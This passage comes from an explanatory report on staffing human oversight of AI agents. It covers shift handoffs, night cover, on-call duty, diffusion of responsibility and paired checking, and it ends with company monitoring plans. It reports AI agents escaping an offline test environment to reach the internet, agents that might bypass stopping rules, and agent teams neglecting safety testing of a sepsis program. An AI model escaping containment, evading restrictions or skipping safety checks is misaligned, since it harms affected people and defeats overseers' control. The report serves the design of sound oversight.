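### Should AI write the handoff?

Software could fill in several lines of the table without Marek's help. The list of subagents, the password's expiry time, the open alerts and the model versions are all in records, and a program is less likely than a tired person to forget one. Patterson and colleagues suggested in 2004 that automatic logs could supplement a conversation between people but not replace it, because the logs of the time couldn't show which changes mattered. AI models are now far better at identifying the important changes.

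In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman and colleagues had a model write handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. By automatic measures, its notes contained more detail from the patients' records than the doctors' notes did. But three emergency doctors who reviewed the notes for 50 patients rated the AI's slightly lower for usefulness (4.0 out of 5 against 4.4) and safety (4.1 against 4.5). They found no error that posed a critical risk.

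Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers who didn't know which was which liked them about equally. The AI's summaries were more concise but left out more, and they averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 for the doctors'.

No one in either study treated a patient using an AI-written note, so neither study shows how such notes affect patients. The models tested are also several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. A better model wouldn't fix Marek's note, though, because his suspicion about discounts isn't in any record. A model could arrive at the same suspicion by reading the code, but it can't report what Marek thinks unless he tells it or writes it down.

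More detail may not help the reader either. The people in the bolt experiment who wrote the most had the least successful handoffs, and an AI model can produce ten pages about twelve agents in a minute. Woods and Patterson describe earlier diagnostic software that explained its conclusions in a single block after it had finished. In an emergency, the explanation arrived when operators were busiest. They had to work out how it fitted with everything else on their screens, and many ignored it.

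Having each agent write its own part of the handoff is the worst option. Although the agent has the most complete record of what it did, the incoming supervisor would start the shift with any misunderstanding the agent already had. A separate model is better, especially one from a different developer, but it should work from login records, changed files and the list of running programs, and ignore the agent's progress messages.

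It makes sense for software to fill in the facts and link each one to its record, while Marek writes the overall state, his suspicions and what to do if something goes wrong. He should write his part before he sees any AI draft, because reading the draft first might lead him to drop a doubt he can't yet prove. This takes him perhaps ten minutes and is the best use of a person's time in the handoff.

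An AI model could also help by asking Marek questions about his note. If he had left out the 5:20 alert, the model could point that out, and it could ask why he thinks the refunds agent needs watching. He would still write the note himself, and the model would catch omissions. This seems promising, but it needs testing against a plain checklist, which is cheaper and carries no risk of invented details.

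### What a fresh reader may notice

A handoff gives the team a chance to correct its mistakes. People who have worked on a problem for hours can hold on to an early explanation even after new evidence counts against it, which researchers call a fixation error. Patterson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a fresh point of view helped people catch such errors. According to Parke and Mishkin, the Mars rover teams that followed Pathfinder benefited in the same way because a third shift reviewed each day's commands before they went to the rover.

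There is little evidence on how well handoffs catch errors. In mission control, eight of 75 questions were attempts to find errors, or one for every two handoffs, but the published count doesn't include how many errors those questions found. Woods told Ohio State University that incoming workers discover the last shift's mistakes and also make new ones, but nobody has measured which happens more often.

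Marek's note could also weaken the effect. If Jonas first reads that ten agents look fine, he'll probably see them that way too. The air traffic procedure avoids some of this by having the incoming controller look at the position before the briefing. Jonas could spend five minutes looking at the display and the changed files, and write down the two or three things that seem odd before he opens the note. He still has to learn Marek's plan before he changes anything, or he'll be taking the shortcut that Bailey and colleagues warn about.

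Jonas should then ask Marek the question from mission control, about the good news as well as the bad. If Jonas asks how Marek can be sure that ten agents are fine, Marek may realize that he hasn't opened the customer-address agent's work since Monday.

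## How should a team cover nights and time zones?

Jonas pauses Ines's agents at midnight because nobody is free to take over from him. The company could instead pay people to work through the night, hand supervision to colleagues in countries where it is daytime, or let the agents run and have an alert wake someone.

### What one seat costs

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That is before anyone goes on holiday, falls ill or takes a course. Suppose each person is away for seven weeks a year, and each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for the handoff:

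(168 + 10.5) ÷ 40 × 52 ÷ 45 = 5.2 people

Four supervisors on watch at a time kept waits short for forty agents. Filling those four seats around the clock takes about 17 people, or 21 after allowing for leave and training. The company would then employ about one supervisor for every two agents, even though each person on watch supervises ten.

The seat would still be empty at times. US air traffic controllers nominally get a break after two hours at a position, and someone else takes over while they rest. A person watching agents alone has to skip the break, leave the agents unwatched or pause them.

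Losing trained people also disrupts a team's work. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team that runs the Mars rover's robotics lost ten people, 17% of its staff, in one week of February 2024, nine of them to layoffs. Training a replacement takes between two and twelve months at half time. The mission canceled its planning on the day of the layoffs. The team then found enough people to cover its shifts for the rest of the month, but it suspended some investigations and development work. A short-staffed oversight team would probably also keep covering its shifts but stop improving its monitors.

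### Night shifts and sleep

Many US air traffic controllers work a schedule of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift. Each shift starts earlier in the day than the one before, so the five fit into four days and leave 80 hours off. But the midnight shift often starts only eight or nine hours after the last morning shift ends.

In 2024, the FAA asked a panel of sleep scientists to assess fatigue among air traffic controllers. The panel cites a 2001 survey in which controllers reported sleeping about eight hours before an afternoon shift and three and a half before a midnight shift. A 2012 NASA study found that controllers slept 5.4 hours before early morning shifts and 3.25 before same-day midnight shifts. In that study, 61% of all controllers and 70% of those who regularly worked midnight shifts had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year. About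 one controller in ten had been involved in an operational incident that they blamed partly on fatigue.

These figures are mostly controllers' own reports, and they reflect a bad schedule as well as night work. An eight-hour gap between shifts leaves too little time for sleep once it includes two commutes and a meal. Some earlier FAA studies found that controllers performed no worse on this schedule than on others, but the panel objects that the other schedules, such as five nights in a row, were tiring too. None of the figures measures how many more mistakes controllers make at night. The FAA and the controllers' union have since agreed on 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and an oversight team could easily copy that rule.

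A lighter workload doesn't seem to make night shifts less tiring. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes a study in which 13 controllers felt more tired on night shifts than on other shifts, although they handled fewer aircraft. The FAA's panel warns that too little work can bring out sleepiness that a busy person wouldn't notice. *A Field Study of Work Type Influence on Air Traffic Controllers’ Fatigue* cites cases from 2011 in which flights had to land without help because controllers were asleep. Someone watching twelve agents that rarely ask for anything could have even less to do than a controller at night.

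### Alone at Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. The control center in Zurich was responsible for that airspace. One controller was handling all of its traffic, which was normal on a quiet night, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the center had relaxed its rule requiring two controllers, and that the other one was on a break. The remaining controller gave his first instruction less than a minute before the collision.

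BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, describes what else had gone wrong. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controller didn't have its visual warning of a coming conflict. The main telephone lines were off and the backup was faulty. He also had to guide a delayed airliner from a second workstation, and he spent time trying to phone the airport where it was due to land. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. When he noticed it, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend while their collision-avoidance equipment was signalling a climb. They followed his instruction, and the Boeing was also descending, as its own equipment had signalled.

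On most nights, one controller could have managed any one of these problems. But they were likely to occur together, because traffic is light at night, so managers schedule fewer controllers and technicians do maintenance then. Companies also tend to run backups and software updates at night. An update could easily disable an automated monitor while one tired person is watching the agents, so a team should pause its agents during any work on its monitoring tools.

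A second controller might have seen the two aircraft converging while his colleague dealt with the late arrival. He was in the building, but nobody called him back. The FAA's panel suggests temporarily closing a sector so that a controller working alone can rest. Closing airspace is hard, but a team can easily pause most agents while their supervisor rests.

### Passing the watch around the world

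San Francisco, London and Singapore are eight hours apart in winter. If a team in each city works from nine to five, together they cover the whole day and nobody works at night. In summer the clocks change in San Francisco and London but not in Singapore, so the Singapore team has to start at eight or leave an hour uncovered.

| Cover for one seat | Hours a week worked between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. | Handoffs a week |
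|---|---|---|
| One site, 8-hour shifts | 49 | 21 |
| One site, 12-hour shifts | 49 | 14 |
| Two regions, 12-hour shifts | 0 | 14 |
| Three regions, 8-hour shifts | 0 | 21 |

Three regions need as many handoffs as one site with eight-hour shifts, but all 21 a week take place between people who can't meet in person. They also need slightly more staff, because 5.2 people split across three cities is 1.7 in each, which in practice means two in each, or six in total. If one of the two is ill, the other works every day. Somebody still has to work weekends, when several of the alerts at OpenAI arrived.

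Two regions are enough if people accept long shifts. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an engineer's blog post, describes a split where Europe covers 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and California covers 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., each in local time. Twelve-hour shifts suit people on call better than people who have to watch a screen. The FAA limits air traffic controllers to ten hours of operational duty a day, even with breaks.

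Most research on distributed software teams covers joint projects rather than handing over a watch. In 2003, James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found that software changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at a single site, largely because they involved more people. Keeping watch takes less discussion than writing a program together, so the delay should be smaller. But if the London team finds a problem with the invoices, it has the same difficulty as a distributed project in reaching someone who understands the old code.

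Authority can be a bigger problem than knowledge. If Leila is asleep when the Singapore team pauses an agent over a possible danger, the agent waits for her to approve a restart. The company can accept the delay or appoint a decision-maker in each region. The regional decision-makers must then follow the same rules, or a task owner could wait for the most lenient one.

### Waking someone up

The engineers who keep Google's services running may spend no more than a quarter of their time on call, according to Google's *Being On-Call*. Two people are on call at once, one of them as a backup, so a team at one site needs at least eight engineers, each taking one week a month. A team split between two sites needs at least six at each. Engineers on call have to be ready to act within five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others.

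Google also limits how often it calls on-call engineers. It has found that an incident takes six hours on average to deal with, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report, so a 12-hour shift should have at most two. Most shifts should have none. Engineers should also be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who are rarely on call lose touch with the systems. Google bases these limits on its own experience and doesn't compare teams that keep to them with teams that don't.

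Ines's monitor would exceed the limit within half an hour. It raises about 400 false alerts in 96 hours, or one every 14 minutes, day and night. The team could let only the most serious alerts wake someone and leave the rest for the morning, but it would then have to judge correctly which ones are serious.

Being on call also works only if there is an alert. A faster response to OpenAI's July 19 alert might have protected the stored secrets, but no alert would have woken anyone during the previous eleven days, when the agents were already on the internet.

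The person who answers a call at night is also not at their best. The FAA's panel notes that a controller called back from a rest break may not have time to recover before taking over. The shuttle researchers worried about how to brief an expert called in mid-problem, and at night there may be nobody awake to do it.

### How rover teams stopped working nights

A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. After the Curiosity rover landed in August 2012, its team worked on Mars time, so planning began a few hours later each week and often ran through the night. JPL's *Curiosity Team Switches Back to Earth Time* (2012) reports that the team stopped doing this after three months. By then the team had cut daily planning from more than 16 hours to 12, so it could do most of the work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

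People disliked living on Mars time. Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone* reports that NASA officials held a vote when they wanted to keep a rover team on Mars time beyond the 90th Martian day, and the answer was a resounding "No". A member of the later Perseverance team writes in USGS's *Working Mars Time* that returning to a normal schedule takes several days.

When the mission's team works ordinary hours, the results of one day's plan don't always reach Earth before the team has to write the next, so it sometimes plans two Martian days at once, or three over a weekend. According to a Curiosity team member's post on Mars Daily, a tight budget has also led to two-day plans. With a longer plan, the rover has to do more without anyone checking on it.

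The Perseverance rover has driven itself for more than 90% of its distance. Each drive has a time limit, and the rover stops if it can't find a safe path. In the spring of 2024 it reached ground so difficult that it kept stopping, so for two months people planned each drive only as far as they could see. Those drives kept the rover safe but averaged 43 meters, compared with 130 for the drives it steered itself.

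Its planning software also cancels any step that depends on one that has failed. When two attempts to collect a rock sample failed, canceling the dependent steps saved enough battery power for the rover to try a third time over a weekend, succeed, and then drive more than 300 meters. Verma and colleagues estimate that the team would have needed three more weekday planning sessions to get that far without the software.

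The Curiosity team restricts what the rover does when they have less information about its condition. One Friday, the rover's data arrived 45 minutes into the planning session, according to a NASA post. The team didn't have time to check that the rover was stable enough to move its arm, so they planned a short drive and observations from a distance, without using the arm.

Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and can garble radio commands. JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023) describes a two-week pause in commands, during which the rovers stayed parked but continued to measure weather and radiation. Curiosity followed a single plan for 19 Martian days, and NASA's *Sols 4023-4024* (2023) reports that the rover was fine afterward.

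Agents are harder to leave alone than a Mars rover. Curiosity's team spent 12 hours planning one day of work for one rover, which no oversight team could do for twelve agents. An agent's mistake can also affect people before morning, while a rover's mistake on Mars hurts nobody. An agent might also find a way around its stopping rules, so software that it can't change has to enforce them.

### The four arrangements compared

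The table assumes that a team that pauses its agents watches them from nine to six on weekdays.

| Arrangement | People needed for one seat | Response at night | Handoffs a week | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shifts at one site | About 5 | Within minutes | 21 | A tired person working alone misses something |
| Daytime teams in three regions | 6 | Within minutes | 21, all remote | The next team doesn't know the project, or the decision-maker is asleep |
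| On call | 8 who share the duty, equal to about 2 full-time | 5 to 30 minutes, plus time to catch up | 1, plus one each time an alert summons someone | Something goes wrong without an alert |
| Pausing or restricting agents | 1 or 2 | Software acts at once, and a person looks in the morning | None, if the same person comes back | An agent keeps running or gets around a restriction |

For Ines's migration, the team should pause or restrict the agents overnight. A night shift would mean paying someone to watch agents that can safely stop. Teams in three regions would need 11 handoffs in four days, mostly to people who had never seen the billing program. Having someone on call makes more sense, but it would add little safety because the software already pauses the agents if nobody answers a serious alert. Waking Leila at 3 a.m. would mainly get them running again sooner.

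### Does pausing waste the night?

The obvious objection to stopping agents every night is that they don't need sleep, and pausing them gives up one of their main advantages. If Jonas watches every evening and pauses all twelve agents from midnight to nine, they lose 36 of their 96 hours. Without weekend work, a migration due at nine on Friday morning would finish at three the following Tuesday afternoon.

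But most of the agents' work is reversible, so they don't all have to stop. The rules below are a proposal for the hours when nobody is watching.

| Work | From midnight to nine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code in an agent's own copy | Continues | Ines can delete the copy |
| Running tests and comparing invoices for invented customers | Continues | Nobody relies on the results yet |
| Adding finished work to the shared copy | Waits | Other agents could build on a mistake |
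| Starting subagents | Blocked | Jonas's list of running agents would be out of date by morning |
| Using the internet or sending messages | Blocked | Nobody can take back what an agent has sent |
| Erasing history or using a new password | Blocked | Ines or Leila has to approve it |

If three-quarters of the night's work can continue under these rules, the agents lose nine hours instead of 36 and finish at six on Friday evening. Leila has to enforce the rules by removing access at midnight, because an agent might not follow an instruction to stay offline.

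Reversible work can still be wasted. An agent that misreads the goal at one in the morning can write eight hours of useless code, and someone has to find the mistake before Ines can delete the code. Agents should therefore stop for the night when they have a question, fail at the same step several times, or have written as much as someone can check the next day. The last limit may well matter most. Twelve agents can do 108 hours of work between midnight and nine, and if Marek is already behind on his checks, running them all night only lengthens his queue.

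The rules also work only if the agents stay inside their intended environment. OpenAI's hacking exercises would have looked reversible in advance, because the agents were supposed to be offline. If agents have escaped once, the team should pause them completely when nobody is watching.

### Agents that need someone awake

A continuous watch is worthwhile when an agent could do serious harm before an on-call person can arrive and catch up, software can't reliably block that harm, and pausing the agent would also be harmful. An agent that keeps a hospital's computer systems running could easily meet all three conditions. An agent that handles payments overnight could too, if a pause would leave customers' money stuck mid-transfer. These agents need two people on watch at night, so that one can take a break or investigate a problem while the other keeps watch.

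A dangerous test doesn't usually need a night watch, because it can wait until people are at work. OpenAI could have run ExploitGym only while people were watching and stopped it the rest of the time. The riskiest part of Ines's project, the switch to the live billing database, can also wait. If the switch takes six hours and can't safely stop halfway, starting it at six on Friday evening means keeping people at work until midnight. Ines can instead start it at nine on a weekday morning, when Marek, Leila and the programmers who know the old system are at their desks.

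## Why do shared duties get neglected, and what prevents it?

On the morning of the switch to the live billing database, Ines, Marek, Leila and two programmers are at their desks. At 10:40 a warning appears on their shared screen. The new database has 212 fewer customers than the old one. All five know that any of them should look into a warning during the switch, but each assumes one of the others has already started. Ten minutes later nobody has opened it, although any of them would probably have opened it at once if alone.

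Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others share the duty. It is easily confused with social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task because a group is doing it. Marek would be loafing if he skimmed the warning because Leila was going to read it too. People may also not know whose job something is because nobody has decided. A written list of duties clears up that uncertainty, but it won't make Marek read more carefully.

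Diffusion of responsibility and loafing overlap. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming experiment with 140 people in 32 teams, where diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more scattered teams. Nobody at OpenAI connected the early warnings about the ExploitGym agents. Any of these problems could have contributed, but there isn't enough public information to tell which did.

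### The seizure experiment

In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students couldn't find out what the others were doing. The other voices were actually recordings. In one, a man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures began to choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell someone.

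| People who could help, as the student believed | Students who reported it before his microphone went off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person reports it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one of n people helps, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of helping. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had acted, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. By the time the microphone went off, after about two minutes, five people were no more likely than one to have got help, and they were slower.

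The students who did nothing were still concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked whether he was all right. Those in the larger groups said that the presence of others hadn't affected them, so a team can't count on its members to notice when they are leaving something to one another.

Later research has made the effect look less general. The newspaper report that prompted Darley and Latané's work, which said 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, was badly exaggerated. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of experiments and found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. In 2019, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and victims were more likely to get help when more people were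 present.

People on a street can usually see that something is wrong and what everyone else is doing about it. An oversight team is often more like the students on the intercom, because its alerts are ambiguous and people on laptops can't see who is working on what. A display that shows only who has opened an alert may make things worse. If three colleagues have looked and done nothing, a fourth may infer that the alert is harmless.

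### Two people watching one machine

Adding a second person to monitor automation often helps little. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compares 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulator. A software aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The gauges and map were always right, but the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals.

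In a study published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, telling participants that they must verify every instruction didn't clearly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants who were taught how people come to rely too heavily on such aids followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The comparison is a little unfair to the pairs, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

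Two studies tested the idea more directly, using simulated chemical plant work. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), a study with 46 participants, those who were told that a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process cross-checked it less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey), a study with 36 participants, two people's combined cross-checks didn't differ significantly from one person's.

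Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also suggests a remedy. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. But when they expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair outperformed the individual. So if Marek and Jonas check the same records, someone should tell each of them what he caught and missed.

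The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for faults. About half of the students received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked every fault for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

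The students' behavior did not reveal the difference. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, took equally long, and said that they had worked hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that students who followed the robot looked at the faults without taking them in. If Marek did this, a manager who tracked how long he spent on each alert would not notice.

The experiment can't show that loafing was the cause, because none of the students worked after a human inspector. Students who had seen the robot mark 72 faults correctly may have just learned to look for its red marks. Each student also had only five faults to miss, and an earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags alongside a robot, found no drop in performance. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the researchers expect larger losses in long, routine shifts, but nobody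 has tested this with skilled inspectors.

Using the robot still led to fewer missed faults. Over the whole session, students working alone missed about 20% of the faults. The robot missed 5%, and the students who checked after it caught two-thirds of those, leaving less than 2% undetected.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, as summarized by the consultancy Human Reliability, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Double-checking may still help, and much may depend on how nurses do it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse asks, for example, "This is five milliliters, isn't it?", and the second looks for five milliliters.

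Independent checks seem to be rare in practice. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medication. Only about 1% of the doses that hospital policy said to double-check got an independent check, and double-checking wasn't associated with significantly fewer errors. Having a second person sign off on an agent's work could easily become the same kind of formality.

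### The arithmetic of a second checker

If Marek misses 10% of faults and Leila also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The correct calculation is:

share both miss = share Marek misses × share Leila misses among the faults Marek missed

The last number is 10% only if Leila works as carefully as she would alone and the faults Marek missed are no harder for her to find than the rest. The table shows what happens to 1,000 faults when these conditions fail. It uses the 25% drop from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, so a person who would find 900 faults alone finds 675 when sharing the job.

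| Who checks | Faults each person misses | Faults nobody finds |
|---|---|---|
| Marek alone | 100 | 100 |
| Both, each as careful as if alone | 100 | 10 |
| Both, but only Leila relaxes | Marek 100, Leila 325 | 33 |
| Both, and both relax | 325 | 106 |
| Both careful, with a shared blind spot | 100 | 53 |
| Both relaxed, with a shared blind spot | 325 | 130 |

When both relax, they miss slightly more faults than Marek would by himself, at twice the cost.

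The blind spot in the table is the 50 faults that look correct to both colleagues. For example, if neither knows that the old program added up discounts before rounding them, neither will notice that the new one rounds them first. A third, equally careful colleague with the same blind spot would reduce the faults nobody finds from 53 to 50, and adding more colleagues like this would not reduce them further. Feedback can make people more careful, but it can't show them a fault that nobody has found. The team needs a different kind of test or someone who knows different things, such as an accountant who has dealt with customers' complaints about discounts.

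### Can more guards mean less security?

After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, but Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding them could backfire. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) sets out Sagan's reasons. Guards may do less because they expect their colleagues to act. Each new guard might also be working for the attackers, and one traitor could be enough to defeat all the others. Similarly, an extra engine on an airliner helps if another engine stops, but it could itself catch fire. Finally, people who feel safer may take bigger risks.

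An oversight team can run into all of these problems. If any of six people could restart a paused agent, one careless approval would be enough to cause harm, and each added person would make that more likely. This is another reason to leave restarts to a single decision-maker. Ines might also give her agents access to more systems because she knows two people are watching.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly it grows as people are added. In Sagan's example, each guard is 75% effective alone and becomes 15 percentage points less effective with every guard added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that other assumptions give very different results. In two of his alternatives, each new guard reduces the others' remaining effectiveness, by 15% in one and 5% in the other. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

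| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points | Each loses 15% of what is left | Each loses 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn doubts the first column because many sites use large guard forces, which would make little sense if six guards were useless. He adds that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force also lets a site require two people for its most critical tasks.

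Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. In the simulation, traitors among the guards could make security worse, and shirking wasted effort and added to the damage, but overconfidence did no harm by itself. A simulation can't show how strong these effects are in real guards. Bunn recommended measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. An oversight team can measure them with little effort by having one, two and then three people check recorded agent runs with known faults.

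Sagan's warning applies to people who all guard against the same thing. It isn't a reason to avoid having four people answer requests from forty agents, because each person handles different requests. But if the requests go into a shared list, everyone can leave the difficult ones for somebody else. Software should assign each request to the next free person so that nobody has to volunteer.

### Teams of AI agents

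AI agents can neglect shared duties too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

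The teams usually gave up more safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. When the agents instead built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

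Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The evidence is weaker for the news recommender, where these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another limitation is that the labels came from an AI model that knew how each run had turned out.

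The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification for the whole team. The lead brought back testing and repairs, while the specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

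The subjects were AI agents, all running on Claude models, so the results are only suggestive for people. Unlike people, agents don't get embarrassed about raising a false alarm. The manager had also told each agent to write one part of the program, so they may have failed to test the whole more out of obedience than from a weakened sense of duty. Still, making everyone responsible didn't work for the agents, and the students who followed the robot also missed faults even though they felt responsible.

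The study is more directly useful for managing Ines's twelve agents. Each translates its own part of the billing program, and quite possibly none will test the whole program. Ines could make one agent the safety lead and let it change any part of the new program except the tests. Marek would still have to check the result, because the lead runs on the same model as the other eleven and may miss the same errors.

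### One owner for each alert

The team's simplest remedy is to send each alert to one named person. If the warning about the missing customers had gone only to Marek, he would have been in much the same position as the student who believed nobody else was listening. The recipient accepts the alert by pressing a button, and the display then shows everyone that person's name. Opening an alert shouldn't count as accepting it, because four colleagues could then forget about an alert that someone had only glanced at. At a shift change, the watch likewise passes to Jonas only after he says that he has it.

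Marek may be away from his desk, so the team's time limits and default actions apply here too. The software should send the alert to Leila only after his deadline has passed, because sending it to both of them at the start would make it a shared duty again. When Leila gets the alert, she knows that Marek hasn't responded and that she is now responsible for it. A second deadline should cover the investigation, because Marek could accept the alert and then forget about it.

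Marek may respond more slowly if he knows that Leila will step in, so the team should count how many of his alerts reach her. The team should also make clear that Marek isn't the only person who can act on an alert he owns. If Jonas sees an agent deleting customers, Jonas should pause it even if Marek is still investigating.

No study has directly tested this arrangement on people who supervise agents, and someone who is given a duty may not feel accountable for it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Expecting individual feedback did change behavior in the Berlin experiments, so after each alert someone should tell Marek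 whether his decision turned out to be right.

### Checking without seeing the first answer

Some decisions are important enough for two people to check, and some laws require it. Before the company approved the switch, for example, Marek and Leila could each have examined the same 200 changed files, with the software hiding each person's list of faults until both had finished. The software should also hide the automated monitor's verdict, because people sometimes follow an AI's recommendation without thinking it through. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* calls this algorithmic loafing. Marek and Leila are also less likely to miss the same faults if they use different methods, for example if one reads the code and the other recalculates a sample of invoices by hand.

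Separate lists also let a team estimate how many faults both people missed. Suppose Marek finds 18 faults and Leila finds 20, with 15 on both lists. Marek found 15 of Leila's 20, or three-quarters. If his 18 are also three-quarters of all the faults, there are 24 in total. The two lists contain 23 different faults, so about one is still missing. The estimate is too low if Marek and Leila tend to miss the same kinds of fault, because those faults are on neither list.

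Two independent checks take twice as much reading as one, so the team has time for them only on a few decisions. For routine work, one attentive person who gets feedback is probably a better use of the team's time than two people who each rely on the other.

### When the named person takes the blame

Naming one person can also give a company someone to blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails despite having little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

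In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first in its statement of probable cause, but it also cited Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

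Marek could easily end up in a similar position. The monitor on Ines's agents raises more false alerts than he has time to investigate. If the company made him the owner of every alert, it could say after an accident that a named person had been responsible, even though nobody could have done the job.

If the alerts had no owner, people would still look for someone to blame and would probably choose whoever was on watch. Marek is safer with his name on an alert if he has the authority to pause the agent, enough time to investigate, and the right to refuse an alert when he already has too many. A refused alert goes to the next person, and if nobody can take it, the software pauses the agent. The record should show how many alerts Marek had open at the time. If he often has to refuse them, the company needs fewer agents or more people, and the manager who decides to carry on without either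 should put their name to that decision.

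## What do AI companies and regulators require of oversight teams?

AI companies have begun to publish plans for supervising their own agents, and the European Union has written human oversight into law. These plans and laws mostly cover what software must monitor and what overseers must be able to do. They contain very little about how many people should be on duty, how long their shifts should be, or who may restart an agent.

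### OpenAI's plan after July 2026

OpenAI published its plan in August, in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The first change expands the use of software that checks agents' reasoning, which didn't cover the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its newer Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring in all other work with tools.

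Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as one for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

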